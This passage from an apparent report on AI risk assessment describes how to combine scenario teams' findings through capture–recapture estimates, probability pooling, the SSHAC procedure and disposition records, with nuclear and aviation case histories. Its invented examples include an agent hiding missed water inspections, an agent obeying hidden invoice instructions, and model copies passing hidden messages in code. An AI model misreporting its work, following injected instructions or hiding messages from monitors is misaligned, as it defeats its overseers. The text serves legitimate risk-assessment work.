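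That method is useful for deciding how long to test a coding agent, but it would not replace the scenario teams. It depends on random samples of the use that the developer expects, which may not include a ransomware gang's. It also ignores how much damage a failure does. A capture–recapture estimate ignores damage too, so the 21 missing scenarios could all be minor frauds or could include an epidemic.

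### How the method did in software inspection

Software engineers have tested these estimates on documents whose defects they already knew. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used data from NASA professionals who had searched for defects in descriptions of what a program should do. Two of the documents, for a cash machine and a parking garage, contained 29 and 27 defects. The researchers compared the true number with the estimate from every possible group of two inspectors, then three, and so on.

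They tried four models with different assumptions:

- M0: all defects are equally easy to find, and all inspectors are equally good.
- Mt: inspectors differ in ability.
- Mh: some defects are easier to find than others.
- Mth: both defects and inspectors differ.

The estimates were usually too low. No model was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best model typically fell short by more than 27%. With four or five, the Mh models had a median error between 5% and 16%. Briand and colleagues consider underestimates more harmful than overestimates because underestimates encourage people to stop looking too soon.

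The version of Mh they recommend uses a method called the jackknife. Its simplest form needs only the number of lists (k), the number of distinct items (D) and the number of items that appear on one list only (f₁):

N = D + f₁(k − 1) / k

Chao's estimator for Mh also uses the number that appear on exactly two lists (f₂):

N = D + f₁² / (2f₂)

Chao's estimator sometimes produced wild overestimates in the NASA data, and it gives no estimate if no item appears on exactly two lists. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report that most evaluations also recommended the jackknife, but that the field still needed experience applying it.

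Attempts to correct the underestimates have had mixed results. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, improved their estimates by sorting faults into groups and adding a factor based on experience. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) adjusted estimates using the errors from earlier inspections and found limits in both the theory and the data. Scenario teams also have no earlier exercises with a known total to learn from.

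Two or three scenario teams are too few by the NASA standard. A commissioner could get more lists by using what each member wrote alone in the first week, which would give twelve lists from two teams of six. Colleagues are likely to share blind spots, which would tend to make the estimate too low. Applying the jackknife to twelve lists would still be better than relying on a single overlap between two teams. However, scenario writers have no text that contains all the answers, whereas inspectors all read the same short document.

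### Seventeen teams and one hotel website

The Comparative Usability Evaluation studies show how little the findings of separate teams can overlap when they examine the same product. In 2003, for the fourth study, CUE-4, Rolf Molich and Robin Jeffries asked 17 experienced teams to look for problems on the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Eight teams reviewed the site as experts, and nine watched people use it.

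The organisers counted 340 different problems. Only nine appeared in more than half of the reports, while 205 appeared in just one. A reader who ignored problems that only one team reported would have missed 61 that were serious or critical.

Musgrove then matched the roughly 600 entries in the reports again, using a coarser rule. When two teams complained about unreadable black text on different pages, for example, she counted it as one problem because a careful developer who heard about one page would fix both. The jackknife formula gives very different totals for the two counts:

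| | Organisers' matching | Musgrove's matching |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct problems | 340 | 145 |
| Reported by one team only | 205 (60%) | 54 (37%) |
| Jackknife estimate of the total | about 533 | about 196 |
| Estimated missed by all 17 teams | about 193 | about 51 |

Part of the gap arises because Musgrove's problems are larger. But the estimated share of problems that every team missed also falls, from 36% with the organisers' matching to 26% with hers. The estimate depends on the formula too. Musgrove counted 19 problems that exactly two teams reported, from which Chao's estimator gives about 77 missed problems instead of 51.

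The study probably makes the teams look more different than they were. The organisers allowed each team to report at most 50 problems, and seven teams reported 49 or 50. To stay within the limit, some of these teams may have left out problems that other teams reported. A commissioner who wants to measure overlap should therefore not limit the length of the blind lists.

A later study, CUE-9, controlled for another possible cause of the differences, which was that teams had watched different users. Molich gave 35 professionals the same five videos of people using a car rental company's website. They found more than 200 problems, and their lists were still mostly different.

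Scenario teams might overlap less than this, because they have to imagine events, whereas the usability teams could use the site or watch someone else use it. Or they might overlap more, because everyone in the field has read about the same few dangers of frontier AI. No comparable study with AI scenario teams settles the question, so a commissioner should publish the overlap figures even if they are embarrassing.

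### Scenarios that only one team found

A scenario should never be dropped from the set just because only one team found it. Suppose three teams work independently and each finds 30% of the scenarios that matter. Together they find about 66% of them, and two-thirds of those appear on only one list. If the commissioner required a second team to have found each scenario, the set would shrink to about 22% of the scenarios that matter, fewer than one team would have found alone.

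The CUE-4 results look much like what this kind of chance would produce. Lauesen and Musgrove asked whether the expert reviewers and the teams that watched users had found different problems because of their methods. Watching users revealed 39 problems that no expert reviewer reported, and the reviewers reported 34 that the other teams did not. This was close to the pattern the researchers calculated for two groups equally likely to find each problem. A team's failure to report a problem is therefore weak evidence that the problem isn't real.

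Finding severe problems can also depend on one or two people. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (1998), four evaluators each picked the ten most severe problems from a combined list of 93. Eleven problems appeared in more than one evaluator's top ten, but four of those had originally been found by only one or two evaluators. People could recognise a problem as severe after someone else had pointed it out.

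There are reasonable objections to the rule. When two teams independently reach the same scenario, that is some evidence that it is realistic, and a single team can be wrong. Lauesen and Musgrove estimate that about half of the problems that expert reviewers report early in a product's development are false, meaning that few or no users run into them. They warn that fixing all the false ones can cost far more than the reviews save. A developer that had to build a safeguard for every odd scenario could object for the same reason.

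But keeping a scenario in the set only obliges someone to consider it. Three invented cases show how the rule would work:

- A team that includes a former water engineer writes the only scenario about an agent that closes overdue inspections. The other teams have never worked at a water company, so their silence says nothing about the scenario. It stays.
- One team writes that an agent could open a dam's gates through the operator's website. An engineer shows that the gates have no connection to any computer. The scenario goes, because of the engineer's evidence.
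- One team writes that copies of a model could pass each other hidden messages in shared code. The other teams think this unlikely but can't show that it is impossible. It stays, and their doubts will count when they estimate its probability.

A scenario's absence from a team's list tells us more if the team considered the scenario and rejected it. Teams should therefore hand over their discarded ideas with a line of explanation for each. If two teams of ransomware investigators both discarded the same plot, for example, their reasons deserve attention. The commissioner can also send every scenario to every team, without saying who wrote it, and ask for evidence that it could not happen. This gives a much better second opinion than checking whether another team also thought of the scenario.

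The rule could encourage a team to submit two hundred thin ideas, because nobody can vote them out. The required fields limit this, because the clerk can send back any scenario that doesn't list its steps, its assumptions and the evidence that would refute it. Near-copies will also be linked as variants, which the developer can answer together.

### Choosing what to test first

The set will usually contain more scenarios than the developer or an outside evaluator can test. Evaluators often disagree about severity, so severity rankings are a less reliable guide to what to test first than they seem. In the 1998 study, no problem appeared on all four evaluators' top-ten lists. In CUE-4, many teams rated the same problem as serious while many others called it minor. Industrial safety teams also produce very different estimates of the same plant's risks.

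Ranking by severity also wastes tests on near-duplicates. Suppose there is money to test three of these six invented scenarios:

| Scenario | Severity (out of 10) | Safeguards that a test would check |
|---|---|---|
| A. A gang locks a hospital's laboratory systems | 10 | Refusals, account monitoring |
| B. A gang locks clinics' billing software | 9 | Refusals, account monitoring |
| C. A gang locks an ambulance dispatch system | 9 | Refusals, account monitoring |
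| D. Thieves copy the model and use it without safeguards | 8 | Protection against theft |
| E. A water company's agent closes overdue inspections | 7 | Honest reporting, activity logs, human review |
| F. An agent obeys hidden instructions in an invoice | 4 | Resistance to hidden instructions, human review |

The three most severe scenarios are A, B and C. Testing them would check the same two safeguards three times and leave the other five unexamined.

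A greedy coverage algorithm repeatedly picks the scenario that adds the most safeguards not yet covered. It starts with E, which covers three. A, B and C would each add two, so it takes A, the most severe. D and F would each add one, so it takes D, the more severe. These three tests cover six of the seven safeguards, leaving only resistance to hidden instructions uncovered. When every test costs the same, this method always covers at least 63% of what the best selection of that size would cover. If costs differ, the commissioner can compare new safeguards per pound spent, but the 63% guarantee no longer holds.

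Selecting by coverage alone ignores severity, so it could choose a trivial scenario that touches four safeguards over a catastrophic one that touches only one. To account for severity, the commissioner can give each safeguard a weight, for example the severity of the worst scenario that touches it, and add up the weights instead of counting safeguards. In the example, E then scores 21 points and A scores 20, and the final selection is still E, A and D.

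Choosing the weights reopens the disagreements about severity, so it is worth letting each team name one scenario that the developer must test, even if the algorithm does not select it. A team could then get a concern examined when no other team shares it.

Coverage also depends on the labels. "Account monitoring" might mean spotting a single suspicious customer in one scenario and linking fifty accounts in another. If a coder gave both the same label, the second test would look unnecessary. Coders should check for this before the selection, with help from someone who knows how the safeguards work.

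None of this determines how many tests are enough. Jackson and colleagues found no objective standard for a sufficient set of scenarios, even in cybersecurity, where researchers have been sorting attacks into types for years. Scenarios that aren't selected for testing stay in the set as untested, and each still needs a probability.

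## Putting probabilities on scenarios from different teams

Two teams may report different probabilities because they are describing different dangers, or because they disagree about the same danger. Averaging makes sense when they disagree about the same danger. But different dangers are additional routes to harm, so their risks add up, and a commissioner who averages their probabilities will understate the total risk.

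Suppose three teams each estimate the chance that a model causes a major disaster within a year, and their answers are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. If all three assessed the same scenarios, the average is 0.03. If their lists have nothing in common and the scenarios are independent of each other, the chance of at least one disaster is one minus the chance of none:

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.94) ≈ 0.088

If we don't assume independence, the total could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.09. It is 0.06 if the less likely disasters happen only in years when the most likely one does, and 0.09 if no two can happen in the same year. The average of 0.03 is too low in every case, because the third team's scenarios alone contribute 0.06.

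Real lists usually overlap in part, as in this invented example:

| Scenario | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| A gang shuts down clinics | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| An agent hides missed water inspections | 0.006 | Not on its list |
| An agent pays fraudulent invoices | Not on its list | 0.008 |
| Team's total | about 0.010 | about 0.020 |

Averaging the two teams' totals gives 0.015, which is too low because each team left out a scenario that the other included. Adding the totals gives 0.030, which is too high because it counts the clinic scenario twice. The commissioner should average the two estimates for the clinic scenario, which gives 0.008, and then combine the three scenarios, which gives about 0.022.

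A blank in the table means that a team gave no estimate, and it should not be counted as zero. Counting team B's blank as zero would lower the water scenario's average from 0.006 to 0.003 only because team B had not thought of it. After the merge, every team should therefore estimate every scenario, including those it did not write. A team that knows too little about a scenario can leave it blank, and the average then covers only the teams that answered.

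An attacker may also have to choose between routes. Murray and colleagues use an "OR gate" when an attacker can try several routes and a "CHOICE gate" when taking one rules out the others. If tricking an employee works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 10% of the time, an attacker who can try both independently succeeds 37% of the time. An attacker who has to pick one, and is equally likely to pick either, succeeds 20% of the time.

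### Pooling rules

Now suppose three teams rate the same scenario at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The two most common pooling rules give very different results:

arithmetic mean = (0.001 + 0.01 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.037

geometric mean = (0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.01

If the developer has promised not to release a model with a risk above 0.02, the choice of rule determines whether the model is released. The commissioner should therefore choose the rule before seeing any estimates.

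The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the teams has the right number and each team is equally likely to be the one that does. It also preserves a warning from a single team, because with three teams the mean can't fall below a third of the highest estimate. But the highest estimate can outweigh the others. In this example it accounts for 90% of the sum, and the mean would still be 0.033 if the other two teams had answered zero.

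The geometric mean suits estimates that are wrong by a factor, such as ten times too high or too low, which is a natural way to be wrong about rare events. If the commissioner applies it to odds rather than probabilities, which barely changes the result for rare events, the teams can update on new evidence before or after pooling and get the same answer. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters, though too little to worry about in this scenario. If a test result cut the scenario's odds to a fifth, updating first would give 0.0080 and pooling first 0.0076.

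A more serious problem with the geometric mean is that any one team can veto a scenario by giving it a probability of zero, which makes the combined estimate zero. Even without a zero, if two teams say one in a million and a third says 0.1, the combined estimate is about 1 in 21,500. A captured team could use this to get a scenario dismissed without arguing against it.

The geometric mean can also give a total that no team believes. Suppose team A rates a ransomware scenario at 0.01 and a water scenario at 0.0001, and team B gives the reverse. Both teams put the total risk at about 0.01. The geometric mean for each scenario is 0.001, so the pooled total is 0.002, a fifth of what either team estimated. The arithmetic mean keeps the total at about 0.01. Teams with different backgrounds will often disagree in this way, so the arithmetic mean is the better default for any total that the developer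 will compare with a limit. The geometric mean can appear next to it to show how much the total depends on the highest estimates.

The report should also give each team's figure, because a pooled 0.037 could come from three teams that agree or from three that differ by a factor of a hundred. A large gap often has a cause that someone can investigate. If the team that said 0.1 assumed the developer's monitoring can't link related accounts, testing the monitoring would be more useful than any pooling formula.

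If the teams' past accuracy were known, weighting them by it would be better than weighting them equally. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where forecasters combine several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI scenario teams have no record of predicting catastrophes, so a commissioner will usually start from equal weights.

### Two earthquake studies of the same power plants

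In the 1980s, American seismologists had to combine expert opinions on another rare danger when they estimated how often the ground under nuclear power plants would shake harder than a given level. Large earthquakes are very uncommon in much of the country east of the Rocky Mountains, so experts had little data and disagreed about what might cause one. Two major studies came out in 1989, and *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) later examined both.

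The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one study of 69 plant sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It questioned experts individually about where earthquakes might start and, in a separate exercise, about how the ground would move. The laboratory's staff then combined the answers.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organisation, ran the other study, which covered most of the same sites. EPRI grouped earth scientists into several teams and weighted the teams equally. Each team gave its own interpretation of where earthquakes might start. EPRI's analysts estimated ground motion themselves, using a weighted combination of models.

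The two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most of the eastern sites, while their medians were much closer. The differences affected policy, and researchers spent several years looking for the cause without fully explaining them. Budnitz and colleagues blamed differences in inputs and procedures, although a reader might suspect bias because the regulator had paid for one study and the industry for the other. They concluded that procedure generally causes more trouble in such studies than earth science does.

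A single outlier can make the means of two studies differ much more than their medians. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800. A second study without the fifth expert would get the same median and a mean about 21 times lower. Budnitz and colleagues say that in some studies a single outlier had outweighed all the other experts, and that even the outlier would not have called the result representative of the field.

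They also found that responsibility for the final result was often unclear in past studies. Experts had too little time to question each other in person, and some complained that the method of combining their answers was a "black box". Most studies had decided in advance to weight the experts equally, and some kept equal weights even when the experts clearly did not deserve them.

### The SSHAC procedure

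In 1993 the NRC, EPRI and the Department of Energy set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which Budnitz chaired. Some participants wanted it to resolve the differences between the two studies. The committee decided that it would be more useful to write a better procedure for future ones, and its report of 1997 separates jobs that earlier studies had often mixed up:

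| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Proponent | Argues for one hypothesis or model |
| Resource expert | Explains a particular data set or method |
| Evaluator | Judges how credible all the competing hypotheses are |
| Integrator | Combines the judgements and takes responsibility for the result |
| Peer reviewer | Checks the technical work and the process |

A person can change roles during a study, but everyone has to know which role they are playing. An expert who is supposed to evaluate the models but gives weight only to a favourite is still acting as a proponent, and the integrator should deal with that before combining any numbers.

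The committee described four levels of study. At Level 1, an integrator reviews the literature. At Level 2, the integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts. At Level 3, the integrator brings them together to debate. Level 4 adds a panel of evaluators. Each evaluator first gives a personal estimate, then estimates the range of views among informed experts as a whole.

The panel only needs to agree on how to represent its disagreement about the science, which is much easier than resolving it. In the committee's workshops on ground motion, the experts disagreed about which single model they would choose, but their answers were "remarkably similar" when they could spread their weights across the whole range of models.

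Budnitz and colleagues accept equal weights only if the experts are equally credible, are a fair sample of their field, and are either independent or reliant on shared data to the same degree. If one of five experts supports a model that hardly anyone else believes, equal weights give that model 20%. Adding four experts who share the views of the other four would lower it to about 11%. Budnitz and colleagues let the integrator reduce the weight of such an expert, but advise against it when the change would barely affect the result.

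This rule needs care with scenario teams, because a team that disagrees with the others may be the only one that knows the subject. Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as someone whose view is both far from the others' and poorly supported by logic or data. A commissioner can apply the second criterion and reduce a team's weight only when its evidence is weak. The developer should have no part in that decision, and the report should show the total with and without the change.

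NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) is the version to use for new studies. It keeps the separate roles and gives more detail on Level 3, based on two decades of projects. It also sets out the duties of a peer review panel that follows a study as it proceeds. Budnitz and colleagues had recommended this kind of review because it can catch mistakes in time to fix them, though they admitted that reviewers lose some independence by taking part. Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have all used the SSHAC process, which shows that it works in different regulatory systems, but large earthquakes are too rare to show whether its estimates are more accurate.

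The process is also slow and expensive. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of the committee's work, much and perhaps most of the effort in a SSHAC study would go into handling uncertainty. The committee wanted results to stay valid for five to ten years, which could justify the cost. A frontier AI model may have a successor within months, so a full Level 4 study would often be out of date before it was finished.

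Something close to Level 3 is more realistic. The commissioner would appoint an integrator, and the scenario teams would act as proponents, arguing for their estimates in front of the integrator while reviewers watch. The teams should record their estimates before the debate so the commissioner can see which ones changed and ask why.

### How SaferAI puts numbers on a scenario

SSHAC's procedure helps to combine estimates but doesn't explain how a team should arrive at one. SaferAI's method for cyber attacks does. After choosing scenarios from their grid, Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly damage from each one as a product of four factors:

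number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They begin with a baseline, which is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. They take it from past attack rates, case studies and incident reports, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario. The difference between the baseline and the estimate with AI is the risk that AI adds. These invented figures for a ransomware scenario show how it can grow:

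| Factor | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 40 | 60 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 1% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $2 million | $12 million |

No factor more than doubles, but the expected damage rises sixfold.

Analysts next choose indicators, which are measurements of the AI model that are relevant to each factor. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, mainly because they are cheap and cover many models. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts how likely a gang would be to complete this step of the attack with a model that can reliably solve the task but usually fails at anything harder. The answers form a curve that analysts can use to convert a new model's benchmark score into a probability without questioning the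 experts again. Once models can solve the hardest task, the curve is no longer useful, and the analysts need a harder benchmark and new estimates.

SaferAI's experts work alone first and then together, an order taken from the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). For each number, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for all four reduces overconfidence. Many security specialists have little practice with probabilities, so SaferAI gives them short calibration exercises, and people with strong forecasting records question their reasoning during the discussion.

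Finally, a computer simulates the scenario many times. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. The results show how often the damage exceeds any given amount, so the researchers can say, for example, that there is a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year.

Every expert has the same chance of selection, so this procedure amounts to an arithmetic mean with equal weights. Taking all the values in a run from one expert also affects the result. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each a 10% chance while another gives each 90%. The first expert's estimate for the whole attack is 1% and the second's is 81%, which average 41%. Averaging the experts' answers for each step before multiplying would give 25%, because it ignores that an expert who is pessimistic about one step tends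 to be pessimistic about the other.

### Objections to the numbers

Multiplying the chances of several steps can badly understate the risk if the steps depend on each other. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 10% chance of success. The attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts if the steps are independent, but once in ten if one skill decides all three. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

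Murray and colleagues reply that their experts estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. This solves much of the problem if the experts do adjust their answers. The method can also include a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a separate factor. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out some connections, including the likelihood that a higher success rate attracts more attackers. If it attracted 30 more gangs in the example above, the expected damage would rise from $12 million to $18 million. Adding every connection isn't practical, because ten factors have 45 possible pairs, and Jackson and colleagues warn that estimating the links could add more uncertainty than it removes.

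The method also gives no probability to routes that nobody has modelled. Statisticians can add a "leak" term for these, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep the model simple. They warn that they probably underestimate risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those risks separately. They don't claim to estimate the total risk, because they covered fewer scenarios so that each could be detailed enough to estimate.

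Few experts understand both AI and the relevant kind of harm, and Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse for biological weapons than for cyber attacks. They try to limit personal bias by using the structured protocol and combining several experts' estimates, and they use language models to produce more estimates. These methods don't correct mistakes that the experts share. Jackson and colleagues suggest that skilled general forecasters might partly make up for the shortage of experts, but say it is unclear whether these forecasters could judge highly technical steps.

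The hardest objection to answer is that there is little data to check the estimates against. Flood forecasters can compare their predictions with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that these risk models describe have not happened. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers at least make some mistakes visible. If a risk model predicts ten times more damage and losses stay flat, someone should review the model. One of their models predicts that once AI systems master a benchmark called BountyBench, there will be a large rise in attacks by gangs that both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. The researchers expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice.

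They also plan to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. These are good checks, though they mostly cover common attacks. A method that predicts ordinary ransomware well could still be wrong about an attack that shuts down a country's power grid. Murray and colleagues concede that even for ransomware, it is hard to tell which model caused a change because AI improves so quickly.

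### When to use bands or rankings instead

A commissioner should leave a single probability out of the headline result when a reasonable change to one assumption would reverse the decision. The same applies when the most important step has no comparable event, as in many loss-of-control scenarios, or when the teams' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred and the teams can't explain why. Their estimates should stay in the record, because later evidence may show which team was closest. For biological weapons, the commissioner may also need to keep estimates for individual steps out of the public version, since they could show an attacker which route is most likely to work.

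Probability bands are the best substitute in most of these cases. Wisakanto and colleagues sort likelihoods into broad ranges with defined odds. A band might run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per year. Bands should always have numerical limits, because words such as "significant" mean different things to different readers. Murray and colleagues also point out that estimates expressed in such words are much harder to prove wrong.

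Probabilities given as bands still have to be added up. Ten independent scenarios, each rated between 0.01% and 0.1%, carry a combined risk of about 0.1% to 1%, which a reader who saw only ten "low" ratings might miss. If the developer's limit falls inside the combined range, the developer can't tell from the bands whether the model meets it, and has to gather better evidence, add safeguards or use the upper end of the range.

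Rankings require less precision and are enough for some decisions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give different estimates of the yearly damage but rank the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. A developer can choose that safeguard without knowing which estimate is right. But a ranking can't justify a release, because even the lowest-ranked scenario might be too dangerous to accept.

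The developer's total should also include scenarios that have no probability estimate, because leaving them out counts the least understood dangers as zero. For each one, the commissioner can ask the teams for the highest probability they could not rule out, then calculate the total with and without these scenarios. If the total is within the developer's limit only when they are left out, the assessment has not shown that the model meets the limit.

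## Making the developer answer the scenarios

A developer can accept a good list of scenarios, thank the teams and release the model unchanged, without openly disputing any of it. Faced with the ransomware attack on the clinics, for example, the developer could:

- narrow it, by testing only the billing program that the team happened to name;
- reclassify it, as a problem for the clinics' own security staff or the police;
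- delay it, by marking it "under review" until after the release;
- stay silent, and file the list.

Each of these problems can have an honest explanation, so outsiders find them hard to challenge afterwards. Two US agencies ran into all four long before anyone wrote scenarios about frontier AI.

### The threat that nuclear plants must defend against

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells American nuclear plants what kind of attack their guards must be ready for. This "design basis threat" covers details such as the number of attackers, their weapons and the size of a vehicle bomb. It works much like a scenario set, because the plants build their defences around it. The NRC revised it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces what happened to the proposals of the NRC's threat analysts.

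The analysts worked from intelligence about earlier terrorist attacks. In January 2003 they sent a draft to the industry, other agencies and state governments, and kept revising it as comments came in. The industry's trade association objected to several items, partly because of cost. It estimated that defending against one weapon would cost up to $7 million per site initially and up to $2 million a year afterward. It also argued that some of the weapons, and a vehicle bomb of the proposed size, would indicate an attack by an "enemy of the United States". A 1967 rule, which the government wrote with a Cuban attack on Florida in mind, exempts plants from defending against such enemies.

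| Item | Analysts' draft, January 2003 | Analysts' proposal after the comments | Commissioners' decision, April 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A larger bomb | The smaller size that the industry suggested | Agreed with the analysts' new size |
| Weapons | A longer list | Several weapons removed | Two more removed |
| Violent insider | Included | Included | Included, but plants can reduce the likelihood by screening staff |

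The analysts held firm on some points. They kept the insider, although the industry estimated that extra staff would cost $5 million per site per year, and they kept a weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners then removed that weapon and one other. They did not explain why in their summary of the decision, and they gave different reasons in their written votes. One commissioner thought the weapons belonged to an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that the threat had grown, but wanted the staff to study whether private guards could reasonably be expected to face it.

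NRC officials said the analysts' changes came from further study of the intelligence. GAO did not disprove this, but it found that the process created the appearance of industry influence, and it noted that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. GAO also called the process generally logical and well defined. The commissioners adopted the number of attackers that the analysts recommended.

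In its reply, NRC (2006) rejected any suggestion that its decisions were arbitrary. It said that the commissioners' votes and memos explained the decisions well enough, and that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners' judgement. After the 2001 attacks, it had collected comments during the analysis to save time, but it had since gone back to finishing a proposal before asking for comments.

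GAO recommended having a separate office handle the comments and setting explicit criteria for leaving a threat out. It later recorded both recommendations as implemented. A different NRC branch took over the first evaluation of comments, and a 2007 rule clarified that the "enemy" exemption was meant for attacks that typically only foreign militaries could carry out. GAO's record does not cover how the commissioners should weigh cost, which was the harder half of the second recommendation.

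Cost can be a good reason not to defend against something, and GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable for private guards. But if cost changes the description of the threat, readers can't tell that a danger has been left undefended. A better approach, which one commissioner suggested for the vehicle bomb, was to keep the larger size in the official threat and exempt sites that lacked the land for barriers. Anyone with access to the document could then have seen which sites were exposed. A developer can do the same by leaving a scenario in the set at its full probability and recording that it has decided to accept the risk. Standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, also separates analysing a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable.

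### The aviation red team

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight members tried to get fake bombs and weapons past airport security. Ordinary FAA inspectors put fake bombs in uncluttered bags where X-ray operators could easily see them, while the red team hid them among other objects, as a terrorist might.

Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its team leaders, complained after September 2001 that managers had suppressed the team's results to protect the airlines. Dzakovic (2003), in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, told the national commission on the attacks that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time. At a European airport in 1996, it got all 31 of its fake bombs through the baggage checks. He said a manager ordered him not to write a report on an airport that had failed every test. From August 1999,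 the team also had to warn local FAA offices a couple of days before certain tests. The first two airports he visited under that order passed everything. He then stopped giving notice, and the usual failures returned.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general confirmed part of the complaint, according to a letter to the president from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures. The inspector general found that the red team had consistently reported high failure rates and that the FAA's mismanagement of the programme had endangered the public, but found no deliberate cover-up. FAA headquarters did not track whether anyone fixed the problems in the reports it received. It sent letters of correction to airlines, but did not routinely copy them to the local offices that were supposed to follow up. The red team's manager said he had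 introduced the advance notice to save money, because machines were often out of service when the team arrived unannounced. Dzakovic rejected these findings and said the investigators had not interviewed many of his witnesses.

If the inspector general's account is right, Dzakovic was also partly wrong to say that nobody took any action after the 1996 tests. The inspector general reported that FAA staff used X-ray images of the missed bombs to train the airlines' screeners, and that the German authorities agreed to add further layers of checks. Nobody told the red team about these steps. A team that never hears back can't tell whether a problem was covered up, lost to bad administration, or quietly fixed.

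The Transportation Security Administration took over airport security. According to a press release from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, its head, Admiral James Loy, said the old programme had sent headquarters reports "that were never acted upon", and that he had insisted on discarding that system. The special counsel accepted his list of corrections but objected that he had not said what had been done about the senior managers responsible.

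### The disposition record

A disposition record has one row for each scenario, and each field in the row makes one kind of evasion harder.

| Field | What goes in it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The team's own text, with the essential details marked | Narrowing, because the developer can comment on the text but not edit it |
| Decision | Accepted, tested, mitigated or rejected | Replies such as "noted" |
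| Reason | Why the decision is right; cost can justify only "accepted" | Reclassification |
| Evidence | Test results or documents, and who checked them | Assurances that nobody can verify |
| Signature | A named person with authority over the decision, and the date | Failures for which nobody is responsible |
| Dissent | The team's objection in its own words, or "none" | Readers taking silence for agreement |
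| Next step | A deadline for unfinished work, or an event that reopens the row | Delay |

The four decisions need exact definitions. "Accepted" means the developer both agrees the scenario could happen and will run the risk. "Tested" means the model passed a test at a level the team set beforehand. "Mitigated" means the developer added a safeguard and showed that it works against this scenario. "Rejected" means the scenario can't happen with the product as it stands.

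If the developer does nothing about a scenario because it is unlikely, the decision is therefore "accepted", not "rejected", and the scenario's probability stays in the total. The same applies if the developer thinks that clinics or the police should prevent the harm, unless the clinics or police have agreed to do so and can show how.

These three invented rows show the record in use:

| Field | A gang shuts down clinics | An agent closes overdue water inspections | A technician at a rented data centre copies the model |
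|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Mitigated | Tested | Rejected |
| Reason | New monitoring flags accounts that search for software flaws | The agent reports backlogs honestly | The model runs only in data centres that the developer owns |
| Evidence | Monitoring caught 17 of 20 staged attacks | No false reports in 300 realistic tests | The commissioner's engineer checked the deployment records and found no rented sites |
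| Signature | Head of monitoring, 3 March | Head of testing, 5 March | Head of security, 5 March |
| Dissent | Each staged gang used one account; a real gang would use many | We asked for a rate below 1 in 1,000, and 300 tests can't show that | None |
| Next step | Repeat with linked accounts by 20 March | Run 2,700 more tests by 24 March, or accept the risk | Reopen if the developer rents any capacity |

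The rejection is justified because it shows that something the scenario needs is absent, and someone outside the company checked the evidence. If the developer had instead written that it vets its technicians carefully, the scenario would still have been possible, and the row would have belonged under "mitigated", with a test of the vetting.

The other two rows need more work. Even against gangs with a single account, 17 catches in 20 attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true catch rate as low as about 62%. It takes about 3,000 tests without a false report to show that the false-report rate is below 1 in 1,000.

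Developers may come to treat the record as paperwork and paste the same paragraph into every row. The commissioner can check for this by drawing a few rows at random and asking the signatory of each to go through the evidence in person. If 10 of 36 rows have weak evidence, a random draw of five will include at least one of them about 83% of the time.

### Who may overrule whom, and by when

Developers' published frameworks give little guidance on this. Stelling and colleagues found that it was not clear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. The commissioner should therefore settle these powers in the contract, before anyone knows which scenarios will be awkward. One workable timetable counts in working days from the delivery of the scenario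 set:

| By day | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The manager responsible for the relevant safeguard or test | Signs a decision for each row |
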